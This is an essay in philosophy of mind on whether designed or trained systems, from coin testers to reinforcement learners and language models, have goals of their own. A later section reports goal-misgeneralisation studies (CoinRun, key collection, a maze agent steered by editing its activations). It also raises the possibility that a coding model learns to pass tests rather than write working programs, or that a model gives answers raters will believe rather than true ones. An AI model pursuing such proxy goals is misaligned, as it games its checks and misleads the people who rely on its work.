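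Elliott Sober, the best known of them, argues that selection only removes organisms and never creates a trait. Suppose a mutation gives a female a useful trait. Her brother lacks it and dies young, while she survives and has a daughter who inherits it. The daughter has the trait because her mother had the mutation and passed it on, and she would have had it even if her uncle had lived. *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation* (Witteveen 2019) gives an everyday parallel. Rose goes out only with blue-eyed people. Her preference explains why all her partners have had blue eyes, but not why Thom, her current partner, has them.

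Karen Neander replied that selection explains more when it is cumulative, with changes building up over generations. An eye requires many mutations. Selection spreads the early ones through a population, so a later mutation is far more likely to occur in an animal that already has them. Sober's defenders answer that this explains why the population came to contain animals with eyes, but not why a particular animal has eyes rather than lacking them.

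Much of the later debate concerns what it takes to explain a contrast of this kind. *The Negative View of Natural Selection* (Birch 2012) reduces Sober's case to the test that selection explains why an animal has one trait and not another only if that same animal would have had the other trait had selection gone the other way. Selection always fails this test, because if it had gone the other way, the animal's mother might have died without young, and then the animal would not have existed.

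Birch thinks the test is too strict. He imagines a traveller stuck in London because there are leaves on the line in London and the train drivers in Paris are on strike. Neither clearing the leaves nor ending the strike would alone have got him to Paris, so according to the test neither explains why he is still in London. The test also gives the wrong answer for moths. A moth is dark because its parents carried the gene for dark colouring. But if pale moths nearly always die before breeding, pale parents would have had no offspring, and the test implies that the parents' genes don't explain the moth's colour. Birch prefers to ask what would have to change in the most plausible story that leads to the other outcome, and argues that selection can be among those changes.

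Nanay had already sided with Neander in 2005, arguing that where resources are limited, the mother could not have survived to breed unless her brother had died, so his death helps to explain her daughter's trait. Helgeson (2013), in *What selection can and cannot explain*, objects that this doesn't address Sober's question, which was why the very same individual doesn't have different traits. Witteveen rejects both Nanay's defence and Birch's. He points out that if the mother had died, the daughter would not have existed, so she could not have had the other trait. The dispute is still open, which is enough for Nanay's 2006 argument that Dennett relies on a controversial claim.

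However, Dennett may not need that claim. The franchise owner in Panama chose the coin tester but didn't build it, and the choice doesn't explain how the tester came to have its mechanism, just as Rose's taste explains nothing about Thom's eyes. On Dennett's account, the choice still determines what the tester is for. He needs selection to determine what brains are for, and it could do that without explaining why any particular person has a brain.

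### From "designed to" to "supposed to"

Nanay's other objection is to this weaker claim. Something can help explain a fact without the fact being derived from it. His shirt is white partly because he avoided dripping coffee on it that morning, but nobody would say that its colour is derived from his carefulness. Nanay argues that a thing's purpose counts as derived only if the design alone determines what the thing is supposed to do.

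Being designed for a purpose is enough to give an artefact that function. A corkscrew designed to open bottles has that function even if it stays in a drawer for ever. A mass-produced corkscrew has it because it belongs to a type that the manufacturer designed to open bottles.

The extra step is also necessary for hearts, because selection acted on the hearts of a woman's ancestors, not on her own. Her heart gets its function from theirs only if it is the same type of thing. Nanay considers three rules for deciding what counts as a heart and thinks Dennett can't use any of them.

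| Rule for what counts as a heart | Nanay's objection |
|---|---|
| It has the function of pumping blood | This is circular, because the rule was supposed to help explain how hearts get their function |
| It has the form of a heart, or does what hearts do | Fish hearts and human hearts have different structures, and a malformed heart that can't pump is still a heart |
| Copies of the same genes produced it | By this rule an eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg would be the same type of thing |

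Dennett might try to save the rule about genes by counting only recent ancestors. But the amphibian's eye and the eagle's eye seem to be the same type of thing, even though they are as far apart in time as the foreleg and the wing. The difference is that selection continued to favour eyes for seeing, whereas it came to favour birds' forelimbs for flying. "Recent" would therefore have to mean "since the organ took on its present function", which would make the rule circular again. Nanay concludes that a programmer's design fixes a computer's function in a way that selection doesn't fix a brain's, so the computer's intentionality is derived in a sense that human intentionality is not.

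Neander and Alex Rosenberg answered Nanay in *Solving the Circularity Problem for Functions* (2012). Nanay summarises their proposal in *Function Attributions Depend on the Explanatory Context* (2012). On his summary, biologists can start with a line of descent, such as a woman's heart, her mother's heart and so on back, and divide it wherever selection changed. Selection then determines both an organ's type and its function, and neither has to be defined by the other. Nanay replies that nobody could put the mother's heart into the line without first identifying it as a heart.

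This reply doesn't look decisive. An embryologist could trace two organs back to the same tissue, growing under copies of the same genes, before deciding what to call either of them. Nanay also applies a less strict standard to corkscrews than to hearts. If a factory makes a bent corkscrew that will never open a bottle, it still counts as a corkscrew because it came off the same production line. Shared origin seems to be enough there, and it is not clear why it shouldn't be enough in a family. It doesn't help to object that a mother's heart doesn't make her daughter's heart, since one corkscrew doesn't make the next one either.

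Nanay later used the circularity objection against every existing theory of function and proposed his own. On his theory, what an organ is for depends on what that very organ would do for its owner's inclusive fitness if things were slightly different. How different they may be depends on what the investigator is trying to explain. If Nanay is right, past selection doesn't settle what a brain is for, and Dennett's comparison with the sleeper loses its basis. But an organ can then have different functions in different inquiries, which is close to Dennett's claim that there is no deeper fact.

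Dong and Piccinini's *Rethinking Functions* describes another account, in which a trait's function is its regular contribution to the organism's biological goals, such as surviving, reproducing, developing and helping others. On this account, too, a brain's purpose wouldn't come from the history of selection. Dennett's postscript defends the biology behind his argument, but the argument also depends on a particular philosophical theory of function, which is much more open to dispute.

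Nanay says he has not shown that computers can't think, or even that their intentionality differs from that of humans. If he is right, people who want to show that the two kinds of intentionality are alike will have to study how computers work.

### Levelling up or levelling down

If Dennett's comparison holds, being built for a purpose either deprives both brains and sophisticated robots of goals of their own or deprives neither. The first option implies that human beings have no goals of their own, while the second allows that robots could have them.

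Dennett calls human intentionality "highly derived", in just the same way as that of robots and maps. He also calls it real, and he says that people can learn to ignore what their genes "want" and choose a highest good for themselves. On this view, human goals are derived in origin but still people's own, which would be impossible if "derived" meant "belonging to someone else".

People who defend a sharp line between evolved and designed minds can unintentionally cast doubt on human autonomy too. In *Language, Understanding, and the Gap Between Designed and Evolved Minds*, a published conversation with the AI model Claude, the blogger jerlich takes the side Dennett opposes. The blogger regards being designed as a deeper difference between language models and humans than any lack of understanding, and suggests that Claude lacks autonomy because its intentionality is derived. But the conversation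 ends with jerlich observing that genes, environment and physics strongly shape human beings as well, and leaves the question of human autonomy unanswered.

The view that human goals are derived too does little to help a critic of machine agency. Saying that the robot's goal derives from the sleeper's assumes that the sleeper's goal is the sleeper's own. If evolution means that the sleeper's wish to see 2401 isn't really the sleeper's, the wish has no obvious owner, because natural selection doesn't wish for anything. The contrast between derived and intrinsic goals therefore makes sense only if some products of evolution have goals of their own. If they do, being the product of a design process can't be enough to rule out intrinsic goals.

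*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) puts brains and machines on a par without appealing to evolution. It identifies intentionality, or being about something, with the existence of a finite structure that generates correct and independent outputs across some domain, whether the structure is in silicon or in living tissue. It therefore rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality for both brains and machines. However, a program could meet this definition for arithmetic without having any goal, so intentionality in this sense is not the same as wanting something.

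Dennett's own test, the intentional stance, is more informative about goals. It means predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. As *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains, this counts as evidence of real beliefs and desires only if it explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. The paper concludes that all viable theories of this kind imply that language agents, programs that use a language model to plan and act, have beliefs and desires. Many of these theories imply the same of simpler systems. Someone who thinks desire requires conscious pleasure could still disagree.

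The capsule robot does well on this test. An observer who knows that the robot wants to protect the capsule and that it believes a flood is coming can predict that it will head for high ground, without knowing anything about its wiring. The coin tester does badly, because saying that it wants quarters adds nothing to a description of which coins it accepts. Dennett sees only a difference of degree between the two, but it is a very large one. Levelling up would give goals to the robot without giving them to every device built for a purpose.

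## The view that learning from consequences gives a system its own goals

Fred Dretske thought the capsule robot, unlike the coin tester, could acquire purposes of its own because it can learn. In his view, the purposes that engineers build into a machine belong to the engineers, but a machine that learns from its surroundings can acquire purposes that nobody assigned to it.

### Dretske's theory of learning

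Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains Dretske's theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Initially the bird pecks at all sorts of things. A state of its visual system, R, tends to occur when a red pellet is in view, but at first R has no special connection with pecking. Because pellets taste good, pecking in state R is rewarded, and R comes to reliably make the bird peck. Dretske requires that R correlates with red pellets, that the bird learns to peck when in R, and that it learns this partly because of the correlation. If R had correlated with gravel, the bird would not have learned to peck in response to it. Dretske concludes that R now has the function of indicating pellets, that being in R amounts to thinking a pellet is there, and that the pecking is an action.

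Nobody gave R this function. Natural selection explains why the bird has eyes and can learn, but red pellets need not have played any part in its evolution.

Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, uses a thermostat to show why Dretske cares about this. When the temperature in Ludwig's house falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit, the thermostat turns on the heater. The cold triggers this, but the thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine because somebody wired it that way. Dretske calls this kind of past cause a structuring cause. The thermostat's structuring cause is the person who did the wiring, whereas the bird's is its own experience with pellets.

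Dretske's account of desire gives less support to the view that a system's goals come from learning. He identifies a basic desire for something with the tendency to form links that lead to it. On this account, the bird wants tasty food because tasty food strengthens whatever link produced it. But the bird didn't learn to find pellets tasty. It had to find them tasty already, or it would have learned nothing. So an engineer who decides what strengthens the links in a robot seems to have chosen its basic desires, even if the robot learned its habits.

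Ludwig thinks the emphasis on history is a mistake. If someone had come into existence five minutes ago with beliefs and desires, people would still explain what she did by her reasons, even though she would have almost no learning history. Butlin, by contrast, accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. This is hard to believe. The replica would reach for a glass because it was thirsty, and the thirst could not be anyone else's.

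Ludwig also points out that beliefs don't have fixed effects. Someone who believes you have insulted him might hit you, plot against you or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants. No single movement is related to this belief in the way that pecking is related to R. This is a serious problem for a theory of human reasons, but less serious for an account of minimal agency, which is all that Butlin takes from Dretske.

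In 1993 Dretske claimed that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and nothing artificial does. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had already discussed learning in artificial networks. A reply, *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), suggests that engineers could build a machine with inner states that are "destined" to acquire particular meanings. The machine would then have to acquire only the meanings through experience, not the states.

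### Functions that arise within a lifetime

The idea that learning creates purposes doesn't depend on Dretske's theory of thought. The philosopher Justin Garson starts from selected functions and argues that other kinds of selection besides natural selection produce them. An infant may learn that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a softer one. If the infant comes to use the piercing cry instead of the softer one for that reason, Garson holds that the piercing cry has acquired a new function.

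Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, extends this to connections between nerve cells. In experiments from the 1960s, researchers covered one eye of newborn kittens. Over the next few months, most cells in the visual cortex stopped responding to the covered eye, and they still didn't respond once it was uncovered. The connections from the open eye must have driven out the others. Disuse alone can't explain the loss, because kittens with both eyes covered kept cells that responded to both. Garson says that a surviving connection has the function of carrying visual information, because doing so allowed it to survive.

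He defines a trait's function as the activity that helped it to be copied more, or to last longer, than its rivals in a population. He argues that this definition does everything the evolutionary version does. It separates functions from lucky accidents, explains why the trait is there, and allows for malfunction.

Critics worry that Garson's theory also implies that rocks have functions. On a beach, hard rocks outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks hardness has a function. Garson replies that scattered rocks are not a population, because one rock's chance of lasting doesn't depend on the others. Karen Neander asked about rocks in a pile, where the hard ones grind down the soft ones. Garson admits that this case is trickier, and suggests that in a proper population each member affects many others, not just its neighbours.

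Garson's theory is about biological functions and doesn't transfer easily to artificial networks. He denies that a connection acquires a function merely because it strengthens when the cells it links are active together, since nothing is competing. Training a network by adjusting all its connection strengths at once seems closer to that case than to the kitten's cortex. A robot's moves compete more clearly, because learning to turn right at a junction makes it less likely to turn left. Butlin avoids the problem by following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who treats learning from feedback as a source of functions in its own right.

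Either way, a function is not yet a goal. The kitten's connections have functions, and so does its heart, but neither is an agent.

### Four updates on a small grid

Butlin thinks that goals come from a particular kind of learning, and that reinforcement learning is an example of it. In an invented example, a robot starts in the top left square of a two-by-two grid and can move only right or down. The square below it has a weak charger, worth 2 points. The square to its right is empty, and below that is a strong charger, worth 10. Reaching either charger ends the run.

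Like the Hamburg robot, this one uses the prediction error to correct its estimates of future reward. For Q(s, a), the estimate for taking action a in situation s, the error is:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the robot has just received, s′ is the new situation, and a′ is the best action available there. The discount factor, γ, is the share of the next move's estimate that counts. It was 0.65 for the Hamburg robot and is 0.9 here. All the estimates start at 0, and the robot again corrects half of each error.

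| Run | Move | Reward | Best estimate in the next square | Old estimate | Error | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start, down | 2 | 0 (run ends) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Start, right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Corner, down | 10 | 0 (run ends) | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | Start, right | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.25 |

After two runs, the robot still rates going down from the start at 1 and going right at 0. In the third run it tries going right again. The move earns nothing, but it leads to a square that now has an estimated value of 5, so the estimate for going right rises to 2.25, above the estimate for going down. If the robot keeps trying both routes, the estimates settle at 10 for the last move to the strong charger, 9 for going right at the start and 2 for going down. Its policy is then to skip the charger beside it and take the longer route to the stronger one.

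The designer fixed the grid, the possible moves, the points, the learning rule and the discount factor, and any of these can change the result. With a discount factor of 0.1, the strong charger would be worth only 1 from the starting position, and the robot would choose the weak one. But the robot's preference for going right came from what happened when it moved, not from an instruction the designer wrote. An identical robot that stopped exploring after the second run would always have gone down.

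How much the history adds is debatable, though. A robot that keeps exploring this grid will end up with the same three numbers whatever order it tries things in, and the designer could have worked them out on paper. History could matter more in a large and changing environment, where nobody can work out the numbers in advance.

### Why an image classifier is different

AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, also learned from feedback. Suppose that during training it gives a photograph of a panda a 20% chance of showing a panda. The photograph is labelled "panda", so the training algorithm adjusts the connections to make that answer more likely next time. The designers chose the categories, photographs, labels and adjustment rule, while the training history determined which pattern of activity inside the network goes with pandas.

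Butlin points out that AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions. It learned to answer "panda" when a certain inner pattern occurs because that pattern goes with pandas. Yet AlexNet doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. He thinks the difference from reinforcement learning lies in the feedback. AlexNet gets the correct answer after every photograph, and its answer has no effect on which photograph comes next. The grid robot gets a number and a new situation, but never the correct move. To do well, it has to learn that its moves affect which situations it will face.

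He therefore proposes that a system is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. A process is sensitive to instrumental value, in his sense, if it is influenced by information about how outputs change later inputs and works to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode.

This gives definite verdicts on several other systems:

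| System | Agent, according to Butlin? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Program that learns which of several slot machines pays best | Generally no | Its choices don't change the situation it faces next |
| Program that plans a route on a map its programmer supplied | No | It doesn't learn |
| Reinforcement learner whose developers have stopped its training | Yes | Its outputs still result from the right kind of learning |
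| Classifier trained to copy a reinforcement learner's moves | No | Its own training ignored the effects of those moves |

For Butlin, learning from consequences is not quite enough, as the slot machine program shows. The consequences must include new situations in which the system has to act again.

The copying classifier is the most awkward case for this view. A trainer could give a network the pairs "start, right" and "corner, down", and it would then move exactly as the grid robot does. If both systems have stopped learning, an engineer might not be able to detect any difference between them. Butlin accepts this, because he thinks agency depends on how a system came to behave as it does. But that difference in history would not help anyone predict what the two systems will do next.

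The grid robot and the classifier do differ if both can go on learning. If the strong charger breaks, the robot will eventually change its route, while the classifier will keep going right until somebody supplies new labels. This difference seems a better reason than the robot's past to credit it with a goal. It also counts in favour of an approach that Butlin considers and rejects, on which a system stops being an agent when it can no longer learn.

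The Hamburg robot, which learned to dock from recordings of people steering it, falls somewhere between the two. People chose the moves in the recordings, as they would for a classifier. But the algorithm learned from where the moves led and what reward followed, not from labels marking the moves as correct. The robot probably meets Butlin's conditions, since he doesn't require a system to have made its own mistakes.

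### Planning with a learned model

The broken charger also shows how limited the grid robot is. After the failure, its estimate for the last move falls from 10 to 5, but its estimate for going right at the start is still 9. The drop spreads back one square per run, so if the robot always takes the move with the higher estimate, it makes five trips to the broken charger before it tries the weak one.

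A robot that had learned a map could do better. Butlin describes the R-Max algorithm, which keeps one table of where each action leads and another of the reward in each situation. Before acting, it works through the possible sequences of moves a fixed number of steps ahead and starts on the best one. The robot would compare 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the long route with 2 for the short one. If it updated its table after one failed visit, it would change course on the next run. The designer still chose the points and how far ahead to look, but the robot filled in the map from its own experience.

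Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems which search forward in this way can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. This is plausible because the robot goes right when its map shows that this leads to the corner and that the corner leads to a working charger, and it stops going right when the map changes. The simpler learner goes right because that action has a high number attached to it, with no record of why the number is high.

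*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a requirement closer to what the second kind of robot does. It treats the ability to model what the outcomes of one's actions would be as the essential property of agency, in natural and artificial systems alike. On a strict reading, this would exclude the robot that only stores estimates. Butlin counts that robot as a minimal agent, which seems reasonable for an account that should also cover animals acting from habit.

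### Who decides what counts as a reward

All of these robots still depend on points, or rewards, that an engineer chose. Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, distinguishes rewards from values. Grinding coffee beans is not rewarding, but it has value because it leads to drinking the coffee, which is. On the grid, the chargers carry rewards, while going right at the start has only value. The robot learned its values, but the designer supplied the rewards, so the view can more easily explain why the robot's intermediate goals are its own than why its final goal is.

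The usual reply is that evolution supplied animals' rewards, much as the search did in Singh and colleagues' simulations, and nobody thinks this stops an animal's thirst from being its own. This is a good reply to the claim that a system's goals aren't its own if its basic rewards come from outside. But it doesn't address the fact that engineers, unlike natural selection, want something from the robot.

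Haas adds that a researcher uses a reward function to tell a machine what the researcher wants, whereas an animal's own brain has to turn sensations, such as the taste of an apple, into rewards. One theory she discusses holds that people also set targets for themselves, such as getting married, and find it rewarding to get closer to them. The grid robot can't do anything like this, but reinforcement learning doesn't rule out a machine that could.

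It is also unclear whether every goal can be expressed as reward. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a reward function can capture a set of preferences only if they meet five formal conditions, one of which is that any two outcomes can be compared. Someone who can't rank justice against happiness, even as equals, has goals that no single number can represent. Reinforcement learning may therefore be enough to give a system some goals, but other goals may consist in something else.

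In a series of essays from 2022, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, describes in detail where human choices would enter a brain-like machine. He divides the brain into two parts. The larger part, which includes the cortex, learns nearly everything it knows during a person's life. The smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate circuits for things like hunger, pain and social instincts, and it steers what the larger part learns to want. Byrnes expects that engineers could copy the learning part without the innate drives. They would then have to write the drives themselves, and these could be unlike those of any animal.

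However, the engineers couldn't write the finished goals. A brainstem circuit can respond to sugar on the tongue, but it has no concept of a particular bakery. A child who comes to love that bakery has learned the concept, and the sugar response has attached a desire to it. Engineers likewise choose the drives and some of the experiences before the system has any of the concepts that its later goals will involve. Byrnes regards this as a safety problem, because the engineers may not get the goals they hoped for. It also weakens the idea that the system's goals are simply the engineers' own goals, passed on indirectly.

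### Fodor's objection

Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin style*, attacked Dretske's appeal to learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates his objection with a student learning to recognise dogs. Dretske needs the learning period to determine what the student's inner state means, so that later uses of it can be mistaken. But learners get things right and wrong throughout, and no clear moment separates learning from use.

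This part of the objection does little to weaken Butlin's view, which doesn't require training to end at a definite moment. He thinks a system becomes an agent gradually, as learning explains more of what it does. Abel and colleagues would like researchers to study learning as continual adaptation that never finishes. The end of training can be more clearly defined for machines than for children, since engineers often freeze a network on a particular day. But engineers choose that day, and it would be odd if their choice determined what the network's states mean.

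The rest of the objection is harder to answer. Suppose the student sees only dogs during training, graduates, and then takes a fox for a dog. A fox shown the day before graduation would have set off the same inner state. So the student may have learned to recognise "a dog or a fox", in which case there was no mistake. If we call it a mistake because the teacher meant dogs, then the meaning comes from the teacher, which is what Dretske wanted to avoid.

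The same doubt applies to goals. The strong charger was always in the bottom right square, so the grid robot's training fits equally well with the goal of reaching that charger and the goal of reaching that square. If the goal is the charger only because the designer meant it to be, the robot hasn't acquired a goal independently of the designer.

### When the learned goal is not the intended one

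In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues tested this doubt using CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through an obstacle course to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the course, and the program was rewarded only for reaching it. When the researchers then put the coin in other places, the program still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the course. Putting the coin somewhere else in even a small share of the training levels made this much less common.

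In another of their games, the program earned rewards by opening chests with keys. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the program kept collecting keys it did not need, much as humans still have a taste for fat now that fat is plentiful.

Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Later in 2022, Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind showed that it also occurs outside reinforcement learning. They gave a language model examples in which its replies included questions about the values of unknown quantities before the calculation. When they then gave it a sum with no unknowns, it still produced a pointless question before the answer.

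The CoinRun designers wanted the program to get the coin, and nobody wanted it to reach the right-hand wall as an end in itself. If reaching the wall is the program's goal, that goal can't have come from the designers. This is good evidence that a trained system's goals aren't always its designers' goals. It doesn't establish that the program has a goal of its own, since a faulty thermostat that keeps a house at 30 degrees also departs from its designers' aims but doesn't want a hot house. A critic can say that CoinRun produced a malfunction and not a new goal. But the critic then has to hold that the program only behaves as if it had a goal, and can't also say that it has a real goal belonging to someone else.

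It is hard to tell from Butlin's account what the program's goal is. In his view, actions are outputs that a system has learned because they lead to more reward. In training, running to the wall and running to the coin were the same run, so both led to reward. The ambiguity would disappear if the goal was always reward and the program pursues it badly once the coin has moved. But then every reinforcement learner would have the same goal, and it would be hard to explain what CoinRun's designers got wrong.

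In 2023, Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues studied a program that Langosco's team had trained to find cheese that was always near the top right corner of a maze. They found parts of the network that tracked the cheese, and they could partly redirect the program to places they chose by altering the activity there. The program seemed to be drawn both to cheese and to the corner, depending on the situation. Evidence from inside the network doesn't rely on what the teacher meant, so it offers a partial answer to Fodor. It also suggests that looking for a single goal produced by training may be a mistake.

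### Language models

Butlin (2022) argues that language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents. In training, a model such as GPT-3 receives a passage, predicts the next word and is then given the actual word. Its prediction doesn't affect the text that follows, so it can't learn to choose a word for its later effects. When people use the model to write, each word it produces becomes part of its input, but it hasn't been trained to exploit this. The model resembles the classifier that copies a reinforcement learner, because it learned to continue text written by people who had goals.

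Developers now usually add a stage of reinforcement learning. Butlin mentions an early example, InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further using people's ratings of its replies. Whether this satisfies his conditions depends on what counts as an output. If each word is an output, the model learns to choose words that lead to a good reply several sentences later, which looks instrumental. If the whole reply is one output and the next prompt is unrelated, the model is closer to the program that learns which slot machine pays best. Butlin treats whole sentences as the outputs of a translation program, which doesn't settle whether the output here is a word or a whole reply.

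This doubt does not apply to models that developers train on long tasks. A model might write some code, run it, read the error message and try again, receiving a reward only if the finished program passes its tests. However one counts the outputs, each attempt changes what the model sees next, and training favours attempts that lead to success later. Such a model meets both of Butlin's conditions. Butlin had foreseen another way to meet them, in which a chatbot predicts how a user will respond to each possible reply and chooses the one that leads to the best conversation. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, calls reinforcement learning algorithms the basis of agency in artificial systems and asks whether such agents could deserve praise or blame.

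Fodor's problem arises again for the goals this training produces. A coding model's rewards may fit both the goal of writing a program that works and the goal of writing one that passes the tests. Human ratings may fit both the goal of giving true answers and the goal of giving answers that raters will believe. If the same outputs satisfied both goals throughout training, the training history doesn't show which one the model acquired.

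Much of what a language model writes also comes from the first stage of training. If it writes "I want to help you", it may be continuing a pattern in human text, or it may have learned to write the sentence because doing so leads to better ratings. On Butlin's account, writing the sentence would be an action only in the second case. Both kinds of training shape most replies, so he would have to say that the model, like any reinforcement learner, is an agent to the extent that learning from consequences explains its output.

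## Whether being designed makes a system's goals someone else's

A system's goals may be called derived because someone else caused it to have them, made it for their own benefit, still controls it, or sets the standard by which it succeeds or fails. All four reasons apply to a coding model when the company behind it chose its rewards, earns money from its work, can retrain it, and grades it with tests that the company's staff wrote.

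### Four senses of "derived"

In ordinary life, these relations don't always occur together. Breeders chose a guide dog's parents and a trainer taught it to stop at kerbs, for the benefit of a blind person who now gives it commands. Balogh (2019) examines a comparison between a trained service dog and an intelligent machine that the philosopher John Sullins considers but doesn't fully endorse. Some parents of a sick child have conceived another partly as a donor, asking a clinic to pick an embryo with matching tissue so that blood from the newborn's umbilical cord could treat the older child. Other parents decide early that their daughter will be a violinist.

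| | Did someone else cause its goals? | Does it exist for someone else's benefit? | Does someone else still control it? | Does someone else set the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide dog at work | Largely: breeders and a trainer shaped its habits | Yes: its handler's | Mostly, though it learns to refuse a command to walk into traffic | Yes: the trainer decides what good guiding is |
| Child conceived as a donor | Hardly: her parents chose the embryo, not what she would come to want | Partly: her sibling's | Yes, as with any child, but less each year | Only for the treatment |
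| Person raised to be a violinist | Yes: her parents chose the violin and made her practise | Perhaps: her parents may have wanted the glory | Not once she has left home | At first her parents and teachers, later largely she herself |
| Deployed coding model | Largely: developers chose its training | Yes: the company's and its customers' | Yes: the company can instruct it, retrain it or switch it off | Yes: developers write the tests |

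The answers for the guide dog are almost the same as for the coding model. But the dog also gets thirsty, and nobody bred or trained it to do so for the handler's sake. It therefore makes more sense to ask about one goal at a time than about everything a system does. A critic can still say that the coding model has nothing like the dog's thirst, because all its goals come from training that served the company. That may be true, but a goal that comes from training can still belong to the one who was trained, as the violinist's love of the violin does.

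A system made for a purpose can still have purposes of its own. Epoché Magazine (2024) quotes the philosopher Kurt Baier, who thought it degrading to regard a person as merely serving a purpose, and uses his argument to oppose creating artificial persons as servants. Baier's objection makes sense because treating people as tools ignores their own ends.

Some of the disagreement between the four positions comes from switching between these senses. Lee's question "Who picks the problem?" concerns standards, as does the enactivists' view, while his prediction that people will stay in charge until computers reproduce concerns control. Dennett calls human goals derived because natural selection designed our brains and because those goals benefit our genes. Searle calls the same goals intrinsic because they don't depend on an outside interpreter, so both can be right. Lee and Butlin could agree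 on every fact about how the Hamburg robot came to dock.

There is still dispute over which of these relations makes a goal someone else's. Causation alone can't, because every goal has causes outside whoever has it. Benefit can't either, since a café benefits from its customers' hunger, but their goal of eating is still their own. An outside standard is more promising, but a musician can play to an examiner's standard and want to pass for reasons of her own. People and current AI systems differ most in how much others can control their goals. A prison guard controls nearly everything a prisoner does but can't rewrite what the prisoner wants, whereas developers can retrain a model until it pursues something else.

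### A being with no history

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson described a case in which none of the four relations holds. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Davidson, called Swampman. Nobody made Swampman, benefits from him, controls him or sets a standard for him, so if he has any goals, they are not someone else's.

Theories that base the mind on history imply that Swampman doesn't want anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that such theories make what a thought is about depend at least partly on functions. If functions come only from evolution and learning, Swampman has none. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* lists Ruth Millikan, David Papineau, Dretske and Neander among the targets, and adapts Shylock's speech to object that Swampman laughs when tickled. In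 *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, Ryder reports that this objection was the main thing keeping otherwise sympathetic colleagues he informally surveyed from accepting the theory.

Millikan, Neander and Papineau answer the Swampman objection by saying that Swampman is fictitious and their theory is about real organisms. Peters (2014) rejects this reply in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* and offers a version of the objection that doesn't depend on an invented creature. The reply is even less help with machines, because robots without an evolutionary past already exist, and a theory that covers only natural organisms can't be used to deny that robots have goals.

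The positions give Swampman different verdicts. Enactivists, unlike Butlin, can count him as an agent at once, because his cells maintain themselves.

Suppose lightning also assembled an exact copy of the trained Hamburg robot, including its estimates of reward, next to a charging dock. The copy would walk to the dock. If it has the goal of docking, that goal can't belong to an engineer, because no engineer built the copy. The original must then have the goal too, unless being built on purpose can deprive a robot of a goal. If the copy doesn't have the goal, the original's problem is that it has no goal, rather than that its goal belongs to engineers.

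A critic could object that duplicates sometimes differ because of their histories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* gives the example of a dollar bill, which is genuine only if the right authority produced it. The Hamburg robot's history gives the engineers a claim to the robot. But people own dogs without owning the dogs' hunger, so the critic would still have to explain why having a goal is more like being a genuine dollar bill than like being hungry.

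### Ernie and Professor Plum

Other thought experiments add a designer instead of removing the history. They come from a debate about determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. Compatibilists think people could be free and morally responsible even if determinism were true. De Marco and Cyr set out two arguments against this view in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*.

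In Alfred Mele's zygote argument, a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of her deterministic universe and everything about its present state, so she can work out which embryo will grow into a man who brings the event about. She creates that embryo, and it grows into Ernie, who does exactly what she planned. Many people think that Ernie isn't responsible for what he does. If they're right, and he doesn't differ in any relevant way from other people in a deterministic universe, those people aren't responsible either.

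Derk Pereboom reaches the same conclusion in stages, using four cases. In each, Professor Plum murders White after reasoning selfishly. The last column below gives a rough machine counterpart for each case.

| Case | Why Plum reasons selfishly | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button just before he starts to think | An operator alters a network's activity while it is running |
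| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life | Engineers write a reward function and never intervene again |
| 3 | The community that raised him trained him to be selfish | A model learns from human text and ratings |
| 4 | Ordinary causes in a deterministic universe | Lightning assembles a robot by chance |

Pereboom argues that no difference between neighbouring cases affects whether Plum is responsible, so if he isn't responsible in the first case, he isn't responsible in the last. Pereboom thinks the best explanation of why Plum isn't responsible is that causes beyond his control determined what he did in all four cases.

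Frankfurt accepts that a manipulated person can be responsible. He thinks only the person's present psychology matters, regardless of whether natural forces or a neuroscientist produced it. Michael McKenna starts from the ordinary case in Pereboom's series and works back to the manipulation cases. He argues that an open-minded person should be undecided about whether Plum is responsible in the ordinary case and, if the cases really are alike, should stay undecided when neuroscientists manipulate Plum by pressing buttons. McKenna also points to new parents and religious converts, whose values can change radically in ways they neither foresee nor control.

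Other compatibilists look for a difference between manipulated people and everyone else. Some propose that manipulators bypass a person's ability to examine her values and decide whether to keep them. This fits Sally, another of Mele's characters, a kind woman who wakes up with a killer's values because psychologists implanted them overnight, but not Ernie, whose abilities developed normally.

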